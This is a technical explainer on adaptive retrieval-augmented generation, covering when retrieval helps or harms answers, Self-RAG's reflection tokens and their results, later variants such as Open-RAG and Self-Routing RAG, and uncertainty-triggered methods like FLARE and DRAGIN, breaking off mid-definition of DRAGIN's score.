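# Adaptive retrieval for language models: when to retrieve and how to use what is retrieved

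## What retrieval adds to a language model and how it can hurt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a document collection or the web to use when it answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who combined a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights alone, with a searchable index of text that people can inspect and can replace when the world changes. Companies now use RAG for customer support and for questions about their own documents. Most RAG systems search once and then answer, according to *Test-time Corpus Feedback*, a survey by Rathee, V and colleagues (2026). Adaptive retrieval systems instead retrieve only when some signal suggests that passages will help.

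The main reason to retrieve is to reduce hallucination, a confident statement that is false or that the evidence in the model's input does not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces the problem to training and testing that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when it doesn't penalize wrong answers. Retrieving a passage that contains the fact removes the need to guess, but a passage that lacks it may leave the model guessing or supply a wrong answer that the model would never have produced alone.

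### Plain retrieval, step by step

To answer a question such as "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a retrieval system searches a collection that its builders have already cut into short passages. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, for example, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) divided Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The search component, called the retriever, uses the question as a query and scores the passages against it. Older retrievers, of which BM25 is the standard example, score each passage by the words it shares with the query. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and passages into vectors, then ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. Some systems then use a slower model, called a re-ranker, to reorder the best candidates.

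The system takes the top few passages, often five, and pastes them into a prompt with an instruction and the question. The model then generates an answer a = G(q, d₁, …, dₖ), where G is the model, q is the question and d₁ to dₖ are the passages. Plain retrieval, the baseline for every method in this field, retrieves once for every question and puts the top passages in the prompt whatever they contain.

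If the retriever ranks the opening of Lincoln's biography first, the model can read his birth date, February 12, 1809, from it. But the collection may also contain a sentence that gives August 1, 1843 as the birth date of Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, like the example in *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025). It contains "Abraham", "Lincoln", "born" and a date, so a retriever is likely to rank it highly. A model that copies the date from that sentence will answer 1843, even if it would have answered 1809 without a passage.

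"When was Abraham Lincoln born?" is a single-hop question because one passage can answer it. A multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more passages. "In which city was Abraham Lincoln's wife born?" is multi-hop unless a single passage contains both facts needed to answer it, that his wife was Mary Todd and that she was born in Lexington, Kentucky. If the facts are in separate passages, a single search with the original wording can easily miss the one about her birthplace because the question does not contain her name.

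### How researchers score the answers

Exact match and F1, the usual measures of whether an answer is right, are crude. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset from Stanford, defined exact match as the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit by treating the answer and the reference as bags of words and taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). Suppose the reference is "February 12, 1809" and the model writes "Lincoln was born in 1809". Exact match is zero. One of the answer's five words matches one of the reference's three, so F1 is 2 × (1/5 × 1/3) / (1/5 + 1/3) = 0.25. People scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on the SQuAD test set, mostly because they included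 or left out inessential words.

Language models tend to write whole sentences, so many studies use accuracy by containment, which counts an answer as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. For example, "George Washington" passes when the reference is "Washington". Some papers confusingly call this exact match too. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) do so in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, and they warn that neither exact match nor F1 fully accounts for redundant or false material in an answer. For instance, an answer that gives both 1809 and 1843 passes a containment test if either is the reference.

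The common measure for longer texts is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen source such as Wikipedia supports. A biography with 30 atomic facts, 20 of them supported, scores 66.7%. A model's score is the average over the texts it wrote, excluding cases where it declined. In 2023, human annotators scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58.3% and those of PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, at 71.5%. More than a quarter of PerplexityAI's facts were therefore unsupported or irrelevant to the person. These scores are now out of date, but the measure still ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to write about obscure people.

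Gao and colleagues propose two further measures for models that cite their passages. Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their cited passages taken together, as judged by a second model trained to tell whether one text implies another. Citation precision is scored one citation at a time. If a supported statement cites passages A, B and C, the citation of A fails when A alone does not support the statement but B and C together do. Every citation in an unsupported statement also fails. A system that copies the top passage and cites it scores nearly perfectly on both measures, so high scores show that the cited passages support the statements, but not that the answer is correct or even addresses the question.

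### The case against retrieving every time

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), a study of obscure facts, provided evidence that retrieval can backfire and the first simple rule for avoiding it. The researchers built a dataset of about 14,000 questions, called PopQA, by drawing facts of 16 types (such as a film's director or a person's occupation) from the database Wikidata and fitting them into templates. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by monthly Wikipedia page views. Ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-3, answered the questions alone and then with a single retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers scored each answer by containment, meaning whether it contained a correct answer from the dataset.

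Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered about 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it answered 19%, compared with 16% for an open model with 20 billion parameters, so model size helped little with rare facts. Retrieval helped enough that a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, given passages from the dense retriever Contriever, beat unaided GPT-3 on those 4,000 questions. For popular subjects this advantage disappeared, and GPT-3 did as well or better without any passages.

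Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule that retrieves only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold. For each type of fact, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of development questions. The best version, which combined Contriever's passages with background text generated by GPT-3, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above any system without the rule. The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half, since with BM25 it called for passages on only 40% of questions. Models below 10 billion parameters gained little, because the best threshold triggered retrieval for nearly all their questions. The rule is harder to apply outside the laboratory because it requires the subject and the type of fact, which PopQA's templates supply but an ordinary user's question does not.

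Popularity seems to matter for a different reason in current models than it did in GPT-3. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the original text leading up to a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points when models completed the text and often more than 25 points when they answered questions. Thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly. So when a current model fails to recall an obscure fact, the fact is often in its weights, and longer thinking is an alternative to retrieval.

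Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, studied the harm from irrelevant text without using a retriever. They took 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one standard prompting method could solve and made many variants of each, adding one irrelevant sentence to each variant. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the correct answer for her yearly spending is $48. After the researchers added that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months, OpenAI's Codex model gave $96 with one prompt and $960 with another.

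With a prompt that elicits step-by-step working, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every tested variant for only 6 of the 100 problems. Sentences on the problem's own topic lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones (63.1% accuracy against 80.7%). Adding a line to the prompt telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8% and left accuracy on ordinary problems about the same.

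Those were old models doing arithmetic. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found significant sensitivity to irrelevant context with a more tightly controlled set of problems. Amiraz and colleagues tested a setting closer to retrieval. They gave seven models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, a question with an irrelevant passage and told them to decline if the passage held no answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that a model answers anyway. Irrelevant passages that the retriever had ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a re-ranker made those near the top more distracting still. Better search therefore finds the right passage more often, but the wrong passages it returns look more like answers.

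How much retrieval hurts also depends on the prompt, and some of the harm that people attribute to distraction comes from strict instructions to use only the context. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with ordinary retrieved ones. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" unaided and "Not enough information" with passages. It was instructed to answer only from the context, and it declined to answer in all 147 runs where the context was true but off-topic. By contrast, in *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, models that had the right fact in their weights mostly kept to it when retrieval went wrong.

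### Repaired answers, damaged answers and clean inputs

A repaired answer is wrong without retrieval and right with it. A damaged answer is right without retrieval and wrong with it. All other questions come out the same both times, which gives an identity:

accuracy with retrieval = accuracy without retrieval + repaired answers − damaged answers

Each term is a share of the same set of questions. Here are one hundred invented questions, with invented results:

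| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without retrieval** | 52 | 8 (damaged) |
| **Wrong without retrieval** | 20 (repaired) | 20 |

The model scores 60 alone and 60 + 20 − 8 = 72 with plain retrieval. A perfect rule for when to retrieve would keep all 20 repairs and prevent all eight damaged answers, scoring 80, eight more than plain retrieval. A cautious rule might prevent six of the eight damaged answers but also skip retrieval on nine of the 20 questions that retrieval would have repaired. It would then score 60 + 11 − 2 = 69, which is worse than retrieving every time.

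The GPT-3 results of Mallen and colleagues fit the same scheme. GPT-3 alone answered 34% of the questions correctly. Adding retrieval with Contriever repaired wrong answers to 17% of the questions and damaged correct answers to 10%, which raised accuracy to 41%. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the repaired cases but only 14% of the damaged ones, so most of the damage occurred when the search had failed to find the answer.

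The more questions a model answers correctly without retrieval, the fewer errors retrieval can fix and the more correct answers it can damage. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval and LLaMA-3.1 answered 49. Retrieval could therefore repair at most 26 answers for GPT-4o and damage up to 74. For LLaMA-3.1, the limits were 51 and 49. These counts don't distinguish between kinds of error. Replacing a correct answer with "I don't know" counts as damage just as replacing it with a false date does, though the first is an abstention and the second is a hallucination.

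A method that guards against bad retrieval should also do no harm on clean inputs, where there is nothing to guard against. An input is clean if the model can answer the question correctly without retrieval, or if the retrieved passages are all relevant. In the first case, a needless search can make the answer worse. In the second, the method may discard or doubt good evidence and so fail to correct an answer that plain retrieval would have corrected. In *RAGStress* (2026), five models that scored between 42.3% and 86.7% without retrieval all reached at least 98.6% with clean passages, so a protective method could raise those scores by at most 1.4 points but could lower them by much more. With corrupted passages, several of the same models scored lower than they had without retrieval.

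Researchers have taken five broad approaches to keeping the benefits of retrieval while avoiding the harm. Self-RAG trains the model to decide when it needs passages and to grade the ones it gets. DRAGIN leaves the model unchanged and searches when the model's uncertainty is high as it writes. Chain-of-Note always retrieves, but has the model take notes on each passage before answering. Others use a second model to sort the questions or check the passages. The newest approach, which includes Search-R1, trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, to search as they reason.

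## Training the model to ask for passages and grade its own answers

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed *Self-RAG* to address two problems with plain retrieval. A system that fetches the same number of passages for every request will give the model encyclopedia text even when the user wants a poem. And even when a passage contains the right answer, the model may contradict it, because ordinary training never teaches a model to follow the passages in its prompt.

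Asai and colleagues wanted a model that would search on demand without getting worse at tasks that need no facts. They also wanted it to cite a source for each sentence and state whether the source supports it, so that readers could check the sentence more easily. Other researchers at the time were using a second model to filter or summarize passages, but Asai and colleagues trained the model that writes the answer to make all of these judgments.

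### The four reflection tokens

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Self-RAG adds a handful of special tokens to the vocabulary, which its designers call reflection tokens. The model emits them just as it emits words, and the software running the model acts on them. They come in four types:

| Type | What the model judges from | Values | What the token records |
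|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The request and any text written so far | yes, no, continue | Whether to fetch passages for the next sentence |
| IsRel | The request and one passage | relevant, irrelevant | Whether the passage has useful information |
| IsSup | The request, the passage and the new sentence | fully supported, partially supported, no support | How much of the sentence the passage backs |
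| IsUse | The request and the response | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | How helpful the response is |

The value "continue" keeps the current passage in use, since one rich passage can support several sentences. "No support" also covers sentences that the passage contradicts. The usefulness grade does not measure truth, so a false answer that seems helpful and informative can get a 5.

Two training examples show how the tokens are used. In the first, the prompt is a question about when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out. The training text contains a "yes" token for retrieval, a Wikipedia passage about the season, a "relevant" token, the answer "October 23, 2016", a "fully supported" token and a usefulness grade of 5. In the second, the prompt is a request for a poem about a sunset. The training text has "no" tokens for retrieval among the lines of the poem and a usefulness grade at the end, but no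 passages.

### Where the grades come from

Paying people to label every sentence would have cost too much, so Asai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 do the labeling. They wrote an instruction for each type of token, added a few worked examples, and collected 12,594 labels for Retrieve, 19,317 for IsRel, 11,181 for IsSup and 3,831 for IsUse. When they checked 20 labels of each type by hand, they agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the retrieval and relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels.

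They then trained a smaller model, the critic, to reproduce GPT-4's labels, starting from Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. On labels held back from training, the critic agreed with GPT-4 93.8% of the time for Retrieve and 93.5% for IsSup, but only 80.2% for IsRel and 73.5% for IsUse, where it often confused ratings of 4 and 5.

GPT-4 assigned the retrieval labels without any information about what Llama 2 knew, and this limitation affects the whole method. It was instructed to judge "whether finding some external documents from the web helps to generate a better response", and it saw the request and a reference response. Its labels can separate questions about facts from requests for poems, but not the facts that Llama 2 could state unaided from those it could not. A retrieval rule needs that second distinction to prevent damaged answers.

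With the critic trained, the researchers used it to add reflection tokens to about 150,000 pairs of requests and responses. Some pairs came from general instruction-following collections and others from datasets of factual questions. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

1. The critic decides whether the response needs retrieval. If it does not, the critic adds a usefulness grade and no passages.
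2. If it does, the retriever searches with the request and the whole response as its query, and the software splits the response into sentences.
3. The critic decides which sentences need a passage, and grades each candidate passage for relevance and support.
4. The software inserts a passage that is relevant and at least partially supports the sentence, choosing the one that the retriever scored highest if several qualify. If none qualifies, it inserts one of the others at random, along with its poor grades.

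Because of the last step, the model sees irrelevant passages marked as irrelevant and followed by a good sentence from the reference response. The second step makes training easier than real use because the retriever's query already contains the answer.

The final model, the generator, learns from this enriched text by ordinary next-token prediction. If x is the request, y the response and r the reflection tokens, training maximizes the average over all examples of

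log p(y, r | x)

The generator's training input includes the inserted passages, but the loss excludes their tokens, which is called masking. The generator therefore learns to write the grades and the sentences around a passage without also learning to reproduce the Wikipedia text. The critic is used only before this stage, and the generator does not need it when answering. Training therefore takes much less compute than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which runs a separate reward model throughout.

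### Writing and choosing each sentence

Self-RAG answers one sentence at a time. Before each sentence, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" for retrieval, and searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

where δ is a threshold that the user sets. Suppose p(yes) is 0.15 and p(no) is 0.45. The ratio is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2 triggers a search even though the model favors "no" by three to one.

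The retriever usually returns five passages. For open-domain questions and biographies, the researchers added five more from a web search engine. The model processes the passages separately and in parallel. For each passage, it emits a relevance token, writes a candidate sentence and grades the sentence for support and usefulness. A candidate sentence cannot draw on two new passages at once, which is a handicap on multi-hop questions.

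A beam search then chooses among the candidates. It keeps the two best partial answers, extends each with new candidate sentences, keeps the best two of the results and repeats until the answer is complete. Each candidate's score is the probability of its text plus a weighted sum of its grades:

score = p(sentence) + 1.0 × s(IsRel) + 1.0 × s(IsSup) + 0.5 × s(IsUse)

The paper's appendix defines the three grades, using probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 within each type:

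- s(IsRel) is the probability of "relevant".
- s(IsSup) is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported".
- s(IsUse) is an average in which grades 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Take the Lincoln question again, with the passage from his biography and the one about his son Robert. Candidate A, written from the biography, gives February 12, 1809. Candidate B, written from the passage about Robert, gives August 1, 1843. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities, which are invented:

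| | Candidate A (1809) | Candidate B (1843) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Relevant | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Fully / partially / not supported | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.30 |
| s(IsSup) | 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Usefulness 5 / 4 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| 0.5 × s(IsUse) | 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
| **Score** | **2.94** | **1.95** |

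The wrong answer has the more probable text, but the right answer scores much higher because of the grades for relevance and support. The method therefore depends on those grades being accurate. If the model mistook the son for the father and gave B 0.95 for relevance and 0.98 for support, B would score 3.03 and be chosen.

Self-RAG made a mistake of this kind on a PopQA question about the author of *The Lie*. It retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and answered "Sam Harris". It then wrongly graded the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported.

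Users can change the weights without retraining the model. In the researchers' tests, a higher weight on support made citations more precise but lowered a measure of fluency, because longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that their sources don't fully support. Users can also set a strict rule, such as discarding every sentence that the model grades "no support".

### The results in 2023

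Asai and colleagues trained generators from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and tested them on six tasks. From PopQA, they used 1,399 questions about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, PubHealth contains public health claims to judge as true or false, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. The two long-form tasks were writing biographies, scored with FActScore, and answering ASQA's ambiguous questions, scored by whether the text includes the reference answers.

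| | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Biographies | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 35.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | – | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 7B trained on the same pairs, with retrieval | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 31.0 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 81.2 | 30.0 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 31.7 |

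These scores are dated because ChatGPT has changed greatly since 2023 and other researchers have retrained Self-RAG on the newer Llama 3. At the time, it was striking that the 13-billion-parameter Self-RAG model could beat ChatGPT by 26.5 points on rare facts and 4.4 on health claims. ChatGPT without retrieval led by 5 points on TriviaQA and about 2 on ARC-Challenge.

The two ChatGPT rows support the researchers' complaint about plain retrieval. Passages raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 21.5 points on PopQA but lowered it by 8.6 on TriviaQA and 15.4 on PubHealth. On the last two tasks, retrieval spoiled more answers than it corrected, so a good rule for when to retrieve would have helped considerably.

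The model in the third row is a fairer baseline than ChatGPT for judging Self-RAG's training. It started from the same Llama 2 and learned from the same requests and responses, but without reflection tokens or passages. It received passages only at test time. Self-RAG 7B beat it by 6 to 9 points on PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth, by 3 on biographies and by 1.5 on ARC-Challenge, but lost to it by a point on ASQA. Both Llama models have an advantage over ChatGPT on some of these tests because their training examples included ASQA questions and the easier companion set to ARC-Challenge.

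Citations improved the most. On ASQA, Self-RAG 13B reached 70.3% citation precision and 71.3% recall, compared with 5.0% and 7.5% for the Llama 2 model in the third row. ChatGPT with retrieval had lower precision than Self-RAG 13B, at 65.1%, but higher recall, at 76.6%.

Outside researchers have since found that Self-RAG 7B is useful on rare facts, but that a system that needs no fine-tuning can beat it. Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026), in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, gave models a subject and a relation, such as a person and "educated at", and asked for the missing name. On MALT, a dataset of rare facts, Self-RAG's answers exactly matched the reference 54.2% of the time. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 13.6% alone and 58.6% inside the researchers' own system, which searches with several paraphrases of the relation and summarizes the passages before the model answers. GPT-4o mini writes the paraphrases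 and summaries, so the 58.6% doesn't come from Llama 2 alone.

### Which parts did the work

Asai and colleagues trained versions of the 7B model on 50,000 examples and removed one component at a time to find out which parts mattered. The ASQA scores come from only 150 questions.

| | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
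| Trained with the top passage but no reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| No retrieval when answering | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Retrieval only when the model emits "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Only the top passage, always retrieved | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| No support grade in the score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

Training with reflection tokens made a large difference on ASQA, where answers run to several sentences, and a small one on PubHealth. Dropping the support grade from the score lowered performance by 1.5 points or less on every task. Using only the top passage lowered performance on PopQA by 3.7 points, but this change removes both the other passages and the choice among them.

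The "yes" row is the strongest evidence against the idea that the model can judge when to search. On PopQA, retrieval with the default threshold raised the model's score by 20.8 points over no retrieval. When the software instead followed the model's own "yes" or "no", the gain was only 3.6 points. The questions were about obscure subjects, and the model was choosing not to retrieve passages that it badly needed.

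PubHealth has the opposite pattern. The full method scored only half a point more than the same model without retrieval, so retrieval at test time explains almost none of its lead over ChatGPT. Training on passages helped more, adding 5.7 points.

The researchers also had people inspect a sample of 50 outputs from PopQA and the biography task. The inspectors agreed with the model's relevance tokens 95% of the time on PopQA and 90% on biographies, and with its support tokens 90% and 85% of the time. Among outputs that the model had not graded irrelevant or unsupported, they found 92.5% of the PopQA answers both plausible and supported by the passage, but only 70% of the biographies. With so few biographies, the 70% has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way.

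Self-RAG's grades can be accurate even when some of its text is unsupported, as one of the inspected biographies shows. Self-RAG began its biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov with a sentence that the passage fully supports, and graded it as fully supported. It then emitted "continue" twice and added that Bodrov was born in Moscow and heads the Russian Guild of Film Producers, neither of which the passage mentions. The inspectors marked the support token correct because it applied to the first sentence, and the two later sentences had no support token.

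### How often Self-RAG retrieves

Self-RAG's best-known scores come from a model set to retrieve often, although the method is now closely associated with retrieving only when necessary. Asai and colleagues chose a default threshold of 0.2 "to encourage frequent retrieval". For ASQA, where answers must carry citations, they set it to 0, so any probability of "yes" triggers a search. The six-task results are therefore evidence for training a model on passages and choosing among several candidate sentences, but they don't show that retrieving sparingly improves answers.

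The researchers varied the threshold on PubHealth and PopQA. Raising it sharply reduced the number of searches on both. Accuracy fell a little on PubHealth and much more on PopQA. Users can therefore trade accuracy for speed, but the researchers reported no task on which fewer searches gave better answers.

Self-RAG also relied heavily on its passages when it did retrieve. Only 2% of its correct answers to PopQA and TriviaQA questions were missing from the passage, compared with 15–20% for the Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models. Asai and colleagues count this in Self-RAG's favor, since readers can verify an answer that appears in its source. It may also be a drawback, because the other models still answered some questions correctly from parametric knowledge when the search failed, and Self-RAG seldom did.

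### Later models that train reflection tokens

Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Open-RAG*, kept Self-RAG's four types of token but changed the training data, the architecture and the trigger for retrieval. Self-RAG had done poorly on multi-hop questions, which they attributed to a lack of training on passages that look relevant but mislead. They made 28,000 new training examples from 16,000 two-hop questions in the HotpotQA dataset, each with ten passages that people had already marked as useful or not. The labels in the new examples distinguish answers that the passages fully support from answers they only partly support.

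They also turned Llama 2 into a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input through only some of its parts. Each affected layer has eight small trainable modules, and a router picks two of them for each input. The 7B version grew to 7.8 billion parameters, about 7 billion of which are active at a time.

Open-RAG scored 3.4 points higher than Self-RAG 7B on PopQA, 3.9 points higher on PubHealth and almost the same on TriviaQA. The gains were far larger on multi-hop questions, where exact match rose from 40.2% to 63.3% on HotpotQA and from 22.1% to 41.6% on MuSiQue, which was not in Open-RAG's training data. Nearly all of the multi-hop gain came from the new examples. A version without the mixture of experts was already 21.7 points ahead of Self-RAG on HotpotQA and 17.9 ahead on MuSiQue, and adding the mixture of experts raised each score by about 1.5 points. Open-RAG also scored 2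 to 4 points higher than a combination of Self-RAG and corrective RAG, which searches the web when the first passages look poor.

Islam and colleagues argued that another model's labels are a poor guide to what a given model knows. To decide when to retrieve, Open-RAG first writes an answer with retrieval switched off, then searches if its confidence in that answer falls below a threshold. They tried two measures of confidence: the lowest token probability in the answer, and the geometric mean of all the token probabilities. For an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the lowest is 0.5 and the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.71.

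On PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth, accuracy rose steadily with the geometric mean but not with the probability of the retrieval token, the signal that Self-RAG uses. Still, using the geometric mean to decide when to retrieve could improve accuracy only a little on these tasks. On PubHealth, skipping retrieval for confident answers raised accuracy by one point over always retrieving, while on PopQA and TriviaQA accuracy was generally higher with passages. Open-RAG's main scores, like most of Self-RAG's, come from a system set to favor retrieval, and Open-RAG retrieved for every question.

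Other researchers simplified the tokens or applied them to new kinds of input. *When to Retrieve* (2024) uses a single token, which the model outputs in place of an answer to request context. *Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024) applies the method to questions about images. Its model outputs one token for whether to retrieve and another for whether each passage is relevant, then answers from only the passages it marked relevant.

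A similar system for images, *mR²AG* (2024), reports accuracy of 96.7–100% for its retrieval token and 91.7–94.9% for its relevance token. The researchers counted "retrieve" as correct for every question in the benchmarks that test knowledge, and "don't retrieve" as correct for every question in those that test only what is visible in the picture. A model can therefore score 100% on the retrieval token by recognizing the type of question, even if it can't tell which facts it already knows.

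*Self-Routing RAG* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with that problem by basing the labels on the model's own performance. For each training question, the model writes five short passages from memory and a retriever fetches five from Wikipedia. The software ranks all ten by how probable each makes the correct answer. If most of the top five are the model's own, the question gets the label "self"; otherwise it gets "Wikipedia". Across three models, 46.9% of the training examples were labelled "self". The label therefore depends on what the particular model can recall, and no stronger model has to supply it.

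When it decides not to search, this system first writes a passage of what it knows and then answers from it, whereas Self-RAG answers directly. Writing the passage first also changes the labels. Retrieval looked better on many questions when the researchers compared retrieved passages with the model's direct answers, but this extra step reversed the preference in 16.4–38.8% of cases, depending on the model.

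Fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so labels made beforehand go out of date. Wu and colleagues therefore retest the fine-tuned model on its training questions and store which source worked better for each. For a new question, the software finds the 30 stored questions whose internal representations in the model are most similar. It multiplies the share for which Wikipedia worked better by the model's probability of choosing Wikipedia, and searches if the product exceeds a threshold.

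The system was tested on PopQA, TriviaQA, PubHealth and ARC-Challenge with three small open models, and it outperformed always retrieving. Compared with the strongest earlier method of selective retrieval, it searched 29% less often on average and scored 5.1% higher, with gains of 8.5% for Llama 2, 2.1% for Phi-3.5 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5. In these tests, unlike in the original Self-RAG experiments, a model that learned when to search gave better answers while searching less, though some of the improvement comes from letting it write out what it knows before it answers.

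## Triggering retrieval from the model's uncertainty

Self-RAG and its successors learn when to search from labelled examples, so every new model needs its own training. Other methods leave the model unchanged and use the probabilities it assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Nearly all the probability goes to one token when the model is confident, but it spreads over several when the model is uncertain. A retrieval system can monitor these probabilities and search only when they suggest uncertainty.

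The argument depends on the model being well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that large models tend to be well calibrated, and infers that a low probability often means the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If so, these probabilities can reflect what the answering model knows, unlike GPT-4's labels for Self-RAG. They are also available throughout a long answer. A search for "Joe Biden" before the model starts a biography may return nothing about his education, but the model's uncertainty can trigger another search when it reaches that subject.

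Using uncertainty to trigger retrieval has two problems. A model's probability can be spread over several continuations even when it knows the answer. For example, "Lincoln was born in" could continue with "1809", "Kentucky" or "a log cabin", and all three are right. A model can also be confident and wrong, in which case it doesn't search. Most later refinements address the first problem.

### FLARE: checking each sentence before keeping it

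Jiang and colleagues called their method FLARE, for forward-looking active retrieval. It builds an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence from the question and the text so far, without passages.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, a threshold between 0 and 1, the software keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, the software turns the draft into a search query. It either deletes the tokens whose probability is below a second threshold, or has GPT-3.5 write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer.
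4. The retriever fetches passages for this query, and the model writes the sentence again with the passages in its prompt. The software discards passages from earlier sentences to save space.

Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he actually attended the University of Delaware. FLARE searches if any token in "the University of Pennsylvania" has a probability below the threshold θ. Searching with the whole draft could return pages about the wrong university, so FLARE either deletes the doubtful words and searches for "Joe Biden attended", or searches for "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

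The researchers tested FLARE in 2023 on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, with at most 500 questions from each dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of two-hop questions, exact match was 28.2% without retrieval, 39.4% with plain retrieval and 51.0% with FLARE. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps, such as "Would a pear sink in water?" Plain retrieval lowered the score from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE gained only about a point over plain retrieval on ASQA's ambiguous questions and writing summaries, and made no significant difference on a dialogue dataset and a set of open-ended questions.

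Much of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA came from the query rather than the trigger. Searching before every sentence scored 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with a draft of the next sentence. Accuracy levelled off once FLARE searched for more than 60% of sentences, so skipping the rest saved searches without improving answers. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once FLARE searched for more than half the sentences, so the trigger helped accuracy there by limiting searches.

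FLARE's trigger is easy to set off, since one improbable token anywhere in a sentence is enough. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, ran FLARE on the newer models Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with θ at 0.5 and a limit of one search per question. It searched for 98–100% of the questions, so it behaved almost the same as a system that always retrieves.

### DRAGIN's trigger score

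Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argued that uncertainty about a token matters only if the token carries meaning and the rest of the answer depends on it. Their method, released in March 2024, gives each token tᵢ the score

S(tᵢ) = Hᵢ × aₘₐₓ(i) × sᵢ

and searches if any token's score exceeds a threshold. The three factors are:

- **Entropy, Hᵢ.** This is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the probability of v at position i. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads.
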